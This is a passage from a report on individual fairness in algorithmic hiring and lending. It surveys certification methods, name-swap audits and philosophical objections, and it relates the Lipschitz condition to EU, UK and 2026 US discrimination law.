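| Biswas | Same decision whatever the protected attribute | 25 trained neural networks | 178 minutes for 21 of the 16,000 parts of one network's input space | None proved fair, 19 proved unfair, 6 unknown |
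| Benussi and colleagues | Similar scores for similar people | Networks with 1 to 4 layers, each 8 to 64 neurons wide | At most 3 minutes per calculation | An upper limit for each network |

The figures for Biswas's method come from *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025). The method divides the possible inputs into parts, removes neurons that have no effect within each part, and checks the parts one by one.

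John and colleagues also compared proof with random testing by running Themis with 50,000 samples on each of six German Credit models. Themis found no violations, but their certifier had found a violation in two of the models. For one of those two, the certifier took 9.5 seconds and Themis took four minutes. Finding no violations in 50,000 random cases suggests that the violation rate is below about 6 in 100,000, but all the combinations of 20 features could still include many unfair decisions.

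Eight of their curved models were trained on data with every protected attribute set to zero, but the certifier still proved two of them unfair. Those two use a formula based on the distance between a new applicant and past ones, and the protected attributes count toward that distance. Setting these attributes to zero during training therefore does not prevent unfairness if the bank fills them in later.

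Benussi and colleagues' results show that removing a sensitive attribute guarantees little under a broader idea of similarity. They trained networks without the sensitive features, which is enough to pass the flip test. But for people 0.25 apart on the metric, the certifier could not rule out a score difference of more than 0.5. The true largest difference may be smaller, because the calculation can overestimate it.

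### Guarantees for averages and for one person

Wicker and colleagues wanted a guarantee that takes less computation. In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023), they limit the average difference in treatment between similar people. The limit must hold for the population in the data and every population within a chosen earthmover distance of it, so it still applies if next year's applicants differ somewhat from this year's. But a limit of 0.05 would allow one applicant in 20 to have a difference of 1, the largest possible, if the rest had none.

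*FairProof* (2024) instead certifies one person's decision at a time. The bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each applicant, it then calculates a distance within which anybody else, whatever their protected attributes, would get the same decision. It also supplies a proof that it used the committed model. Suppose the distance between people is the difference in their scores. With a single cut-off of 0.60, Clark's certificate would cover a distance of 0.02 and Evans's 0.03. With the bank's two cut-offs, both distances would be zero, because changing either person's group would reverse their decision.

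This kind of certificate works with yes-or-no decisions because the range it covers shrinks to zero for people at the decision threshold. It also gives a refused applicant some evidence without disclosing other people's files.

### Building the guarantee into training

Benussi and colleagues also used their solver during training. For each person in the data, it finds the similar applicant whom the network treats most differently, and training then reduces that difference. The networks had at most two hidden layers and 64 neurons, and took about three hours to train on average. For those with more than one hidden layer, the certified limit was on average 27,739 times lower than for networks trained with SenSR, which has no formal guarantee. Ratios this large arise when the limits are close to zero. Balanced accuracy rose slightly, so the networks did not reach these limits by giving everyone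 the same score.

Zhang and Sun start with a network whose weights are nearly zero and prove it fair before training, which avoids running a solver at every step. For six datasets this took between 2 and 38 minutes. Training then uses randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. Each time the program trains on a person's record, it either keeps the real protected attribute or replaces it with another value at random. It sets the probability of replacement so that, on average, the attribute has no effect on the relevant weights.

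The main networks had five hidden layers ranging from 64 to 4 neurons, and the method also ran on a network with 8.4 million weights. Training on Adult took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training. Every person in the test data passed the flip test on all six datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average and by 4.8 on COMPAS.

Zhang and Sun's argument is too weak to support their claim that the trained networks are provably fair. Under their key theorem, an update is expected to preserve fairness, but the theorem relies on approximations that hold for small updates with little random variation. A particular training run could still make a network less fair. They used the certifier only on the untrained networks and checked the trained ones by flipping attributes in the test data, which can find violations but can't prove that none exist. The guarantee also covers only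 changes to the protected attribute. A network that never received the attribute would automatically have the same guarantee, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Changing only a name

Written applications may have no column for sex or race that an auditor can change. To test a language model that screens them, the auditor can instead change the applicant's name or pronouns and leave the rest of the text alone. Petersen and colleagues tested BERT on biographies this way.

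The auditor should run each unchanged application more than once, because language models often choose their words partly at random and can give the same application different answers. If 4% of decisions change between identical runs and 6% change after a name swap, most of that 6% is due to chance. The auditor should also report how many individual decisions changed, not just the average gap between names, because many decisions can change even when the average gap is small. Galhotra and colleagues' model had a gap of 0.5 points, yet 11.3% of its decisions changed.

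A careful name swap can show that the name affected the decision, but not which association was responsible, because a name may suggest age and social class as well as sex and race. Finding no effect doesn't rule out discrimination either, since the model may respond to a women's college or a career break that the auditor left unchanged.

Name swaps, like other tests on altered copies, don't show how a model treats two applicants whose experience differs slightly. To test those cases, an auditor could pair real applications that recruiters consider equally strong and compare the model's outputs. This again requires a judgement about who is similar, which the auditor avoids when changing only a name.

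## Would an individually fair classifier be fair, and would it be lawful?

A classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still be unfair or unlawful. The condition limits how differently an employer may treat two candidates, but the employer could still treat both badly. The condition also doesn't match the tests for discrimination that courts apply.

Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job. A classifier scores each of them from 0 to 1, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.60. Four men and two women reach the cut-off. Reyes, a man, scores 0.68 and gets an interview, but Usher, a woman, scores 0.58 and doesn't get one. Their records are very similar, except that Usher took a two-year career break. Any cut-off violates the individual fairness condition, so the employer applies the condition to the scores instead of the interview decisions.

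### Rejecting everyone

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) raises four objections to individual fairness as a definition of fairness. One is that a college could treat similar applicants similarly by rejecting all of them, but those who would have done well could still complain of unfairness. Defendants could also complain if the designers of an individually fair risk score raised everyone's score by the same amount for no reason.

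One might reply that these people have suffered some wrong other than unfairness, because they can't point to somebody similar who did better and so their complaint is non-comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints, and leaves open whether non-comparative ones are strictly about fairness. Fleisher answers that, whatever we call the wrong, a criterion that permits plainly wrong decisions has no claim to priority over other criteria.

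A better defence is that the condition was never meant to be used alone. Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it, and rejecting everyone would have a high expected loss for an employer that needs good recruits. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, also treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. Fleisher argues only that similar treatment is "at best" a necessary condition, and so could accept this defence.

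But minimising loss protects candidates only if the employer loses something by overlooking them. If interviewing an unsuitable candidate costs $500 and overlooking a suitable one costs nothing, the cheapest policy is to interview nobody.

The defence also assumes that fairness always requires the condition. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a similar principle would forbid sharp legal limits such as a minimum driving age. Few people think it unfair that someone may drive on the day they reach that age but not the day before. Treating a violation as evidence of unfairness, as Fleisher suggests, is safer than treating it as proof.

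### Judgements behind the metric

Fleisher also objects that metrics learned from people can reproduce their prejudices, and that consulting more people won't necessarily help. Suppose recruiters place Usher 0.30 too far from Reyes on average because of her career break, and their individual answers typically vary by 0.20 around that average. Averaging the answers of 100 recruiters reduces the random variation to 0.02 but leaves the shared error of 0.30. Fleisher recommends also checking group statistics. Here the employer interviews 40% of the men and 20% of the women, which is a reason to examine the metric, though it doesn't prove that the metric is biased.

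The employer could instead let a program find the features that best predict job performance, and measure similarity on those. Eva objects that this program may be unfair, and that using individual fairness to check it would require another metric. Equally accurate programs may also rely on different features, so the employer cannot use accuracy to choose between the resulting metrics. One program might use years of experience, which would place Usher and Reyes far apart, while another might use test results, which would place them close together.

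Choosing a metric also requires moral judgements. Fleisher compares two universities:

- One learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back.
- The other adds points to black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and they have less access to preparation.

Each university can construct a metric under which it is individually fair. We can't say that one uses race fairly and the other doesn't without a view about fairness that the Lipschitz condition doesn't supply. Fleisher concludes that defining fairness as individual fairness would be circular.

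I think this objection succeeds against the definition but not against using the condition as a check.

Once the employer decides that career breaks should not count, the metric applies that decision to all 190 pairs of the 20 candidates, and the condition identifies pairs whose scores differ too much. Fleisher accepts that this could be useful.

Eva would rather avoid comparing individuals and proposes base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between the shares of each group who would do well. If 50% of the men and 40% of the women would do well in the job, the average scores should differ by 0.10. But this criterion cannot detect a swap between a strong woman's score and a weak woman's, because the average stays the same. Eva replies that other group criteria would detect many such swaps, though they could easily miss a single one. Base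 rate tracking also needs reliable records of who did well, which unfair treatment at work could distort.

### Values that share no scale

Fleisher's remaining objection is that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose Bridget and Claire, who have equal grades and test scores of 1300, apply to a university. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee may reasonably remain undecided, even though Claire's application has improved.

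Fleisher argues that no metric can represent this. Let Alice be the ideal applicant, and read "undecided" as "equally far from Alice":

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1300)

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1320)

d(Alice, Claire with 1320) < d(Alice, Claire with 1300)

No three numbers satisfy all of these statements.

Treating indecision as equality is the questionable step. The committee could say without contradiction that Claire's distance fell from 0.20 to 0.19 and that Bridget's is between 0.15 and 0.25. But if the values share no scale, no distance in that range is the true one, and any number the committee picks is partly arbitrary. An employer that gives each candidate a single score has the same problem even before it chooses a metric.

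### Harming a group without increasing any distance

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows that changing an individually fair classifier can harm one group without violating the condition. The condition only limits how far apart scores may be, so it permits any change that moves no two scores further apart. The table shows two such changes for the six candidates who got interviews and for Usher.

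| Candidate | Sex | Original score | Every score lowered by 0.06 | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owens | man | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Price | man | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Quinn | man | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Reyes | man | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Shaw | woman | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Tran | woman | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Usher | woman | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

To reverse the order, the employer replaces each score r with 1.20 − r. For any two scores r and s,

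|(1.20 − r) − (1.20 − s)| = |r − s|

Owens and Quinn, for example, are 0.10 apart before and after. The new scores satisfy the condition exactly as well as the old ones did, whatever the metric. Yet all six candidates who had interviews lose them, and the 14 who were rejected now pass. (The new scores stay between 0 and 1 if nobody originally scored below 0.20.)

Such a reversal would ruin an accurate classifier, so an employer that wanted good recruits wouldn't make it. Lowering every score by 0.06 harms accuracy less, but with the cut-off still at 0.60, both women lose their interviews and all four men keep theirs. Räz points out that the shift has this effect only when one group is concentrated just above the cut-off and nobody adjusts the cut-off to match.

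An employer can also target part of the scale, for example by giving everyone between 0.59 and 0.66 a score of 0.59 and subtracting 0.07 from all higher scores. No two scores move further apart and nobody overtakes anybody else, but Shaw and Tran again lose their interviews. Räz notes that a check of the ranking would miss such a change, and that it could happen innocently when somebody sorts scores into bands. If a group is overrepresented in a range and both groups have equal shares above it, reversing the order only within that range can open a gap in average scores twice as large as giving everyone in the range its lowest score would.

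Minimising loss does less to prevent these targeted changes, because they can leave most predictions intact. A group statistic would reveal the harm in this example, since women's interview rate falls from 20% to zero. Räz therefore recommends combining individual and group criteria and, where the order of candidates matters, requiring the classifier to preserve that order.

### Why more features can weaken the condition

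The condition may also exclude very few classifiers if the metric uses many features. Räz proves this for an extreme case in which every candidate's record contains something unique, such as a photograph, and the metric places any two different records at distance 1. Two people's chances of an interview can't differ by more than 1, so every classifier satisfies the condition with L = 1.

Less extreme metrics can have a similar effect. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.02 on each feature and the metric adds up the differences. The candidates are 0.10 apart with five features but 1.00 apart with fifty, which lets the employer treat them as differently as it likes. If the metric averaged the differences instead, the distance would stay at 0.02. The problem therefore depends on the total weight the metric gives to details that distinguish people, not just on the number of features.

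Checking protected attributes one at a time can also miss unfairness. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) proves that a classifier can be individually fair for each of two attributes but not for the pair. Suppose a white man would get the same score as a white woman or a black man with the same record, but a black woman with that record would score lower. A test would have to change both his sex and his race to detect the difference.

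### The comparator in discrimination law

Discrimination law also relies on comparing a complainant with a comparator, a similar or similarly situated person (*Mutatis Mutandis*, 2024). Traditional tests for discrimination, such as sending employers matched applications, use the same kind of pair.

| | Similarity metric | Legal comparator |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | Every pair of candidates | A complainant and a real or hypothetical person |
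| Result | A distance | A judgement that their situations are comparable or not |
| Difference at issue | Any difference in treatment that is too large for the distance | Worse treatment connected with a protected characteristic |

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The UK's Equality Act 2010 draws a similar distinction.

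A violation of individual fairness is not always unlawful. If an employer interviews one man and rejects another with an almost identical record, it may violate the Lipschitz condition without discriminating on any protected ground.

Conversely, an individually fair classifier may discriminate directly. Suppose the metric adds 0.20 to the distance between two people of different sexes. With L = 1, a woman with the same record as Reyes could then score 0.48 while Reyes scores 0.68, and she would miss an interview solely because of her sex. EU law permits direct discrimination only under exceptions it expressly provides, so the employer couldn't defend itself merely by showing that sex improves its predictions.

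There is no standard metric for deciding which situations are comparable, and *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes similarity as the subject of a complex, continuing legal debate. Legal protection also varies by characteristic. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that the main US law on age discrimination in employment protects older workers, starting at age 40, whereas the distance between two ages is the same in both directions.

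### When a correction risks being unlawful

Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Mitigation Methods*, use the same numbers of applicants and interviews to illustrate the legal risk of correcting a classifier. Their correction changes the interviewees from four men and two women to three of each. In the running example, the simplest such correction replaces Reyes with Usher, who has a lower score. If the employer makes this swap because of the applicants' sex, it risks direct discrimination against Reyes.

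Waller and colleagues say that UK law forbids changing an outcome because of a protected characteristic, except in special cases of positive action. Positive action means proportionate steps to help a group overcome a disadvantage, meet its particular needs or take part in an activity. They say it usually involves practices that promote fairness rather than changes to individual decisions.

The risk depends on when the employer uses information about sex:

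- **During an audit**, it can compare men's and women's results without changing anybody's score.
- **During training**, a mitigation method can use sex to adjust the model, even if the finished model never receives it. Waller and colleagues warn that any method with knowledge of protected attributes may end up favouring one group unlawfully.
- **During the decision**, separate cut-offs or bonus points make a candidate's result depend openly on sex. Waller and colleagues consider post-processing especially risky for this reason.

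Removing sex from the classifier may leave close proxies for it, and some legal scholars argue that relying on a very close proxy can also be direct discrimination. A safer correction would be to stop counting career breaks against anyone. This could raise Usher's score without treating men and women differently. The employer would still have to check how the change affects both groups.

### United States law in 2026

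Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has a significantly worse effect on a protected group. Under the disparate impact test described in Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, Usher would have to show that a particular practice, such as counting career breaks, had an unequal effect. The employer would then have to show that the practice was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Usher could still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects.

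A common rule of thumb compares the groups' selection rates and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning. Here the rates are 20% and 40%, so the ratio is 50%.

The federal government is now retreating from disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that disparate impact guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Mondaq reports that, under the department's opinion, selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders disagree and argue that Supreme Court precedent allows both parts of Title VII to be enforced as written. The opinion does not repeal the statute.

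On 30 June the EEOC also withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this doesn't overturn the Supreme Court decisions on such plans. But employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The EEOC was also due to withdraw its separate guidelines on selection procedures, and the National Law Review reported that a final rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

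These changes make corrections based on sex or race riskier, but group statistics still matter. Ogletree Deakins warns that statistics that once supported a disparate-impact claim may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

### What the employer would have to justify

The employer would first have to defend its metric. Suppose Reyes and Usher are 0.05 apart if career breaks don't count and 0.20 apart if they do. Their scores differ by 0.10, so with L = 1 the classifier violates the condition under the first metric and satisfies it under the second. Choosing the second metric would produce a better fairness result, but if women take more career breaks than men, it might conceal indirect discrimination. The employer would need evidence that a break affects performance in this job. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* similarly argues that, under EU law, fairness measures that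 preserve existing inequalities can require legal justification.

To find out whether career breaks disadvantage women, the employer needs to know candidates' sex. Waller and colleagues say that data protection law requires an employer to justify collecting, using and storing such information, and that some organisations avoid collecting it because they misunderstand the law. The employer could use the data only for audits and keep it from the people and programs that make decisions. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* that in July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the annual workforce reports it requires from larger employers. If that requirement ends, an employer would still need its own data to check its classifier.

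The employer would also have to justify its choice of L. With L = 2, the scores satisfy the condition under either metric, because 0.10 is no more than 2 × 0.05. The employer would then have to explain why a difference of 0.05 between two candidates justifies a difference of 0.10 in their scores. None of the legal definitions above gives a value for L, and the 80% rule compares groups rather than pairs of people.

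Even a good explanation would cover only the scores, but Usher would challenge the decision to interview Reyes and not her. In the UK and the EU, if she produced enough initial evidence of discrimination, the employer would have to show that sex did not cause the difference or, generally in cases of indirect discrimination, that its practice was a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. But Usher may need to know how the classifier treated Reyes to produce that initial evidence.
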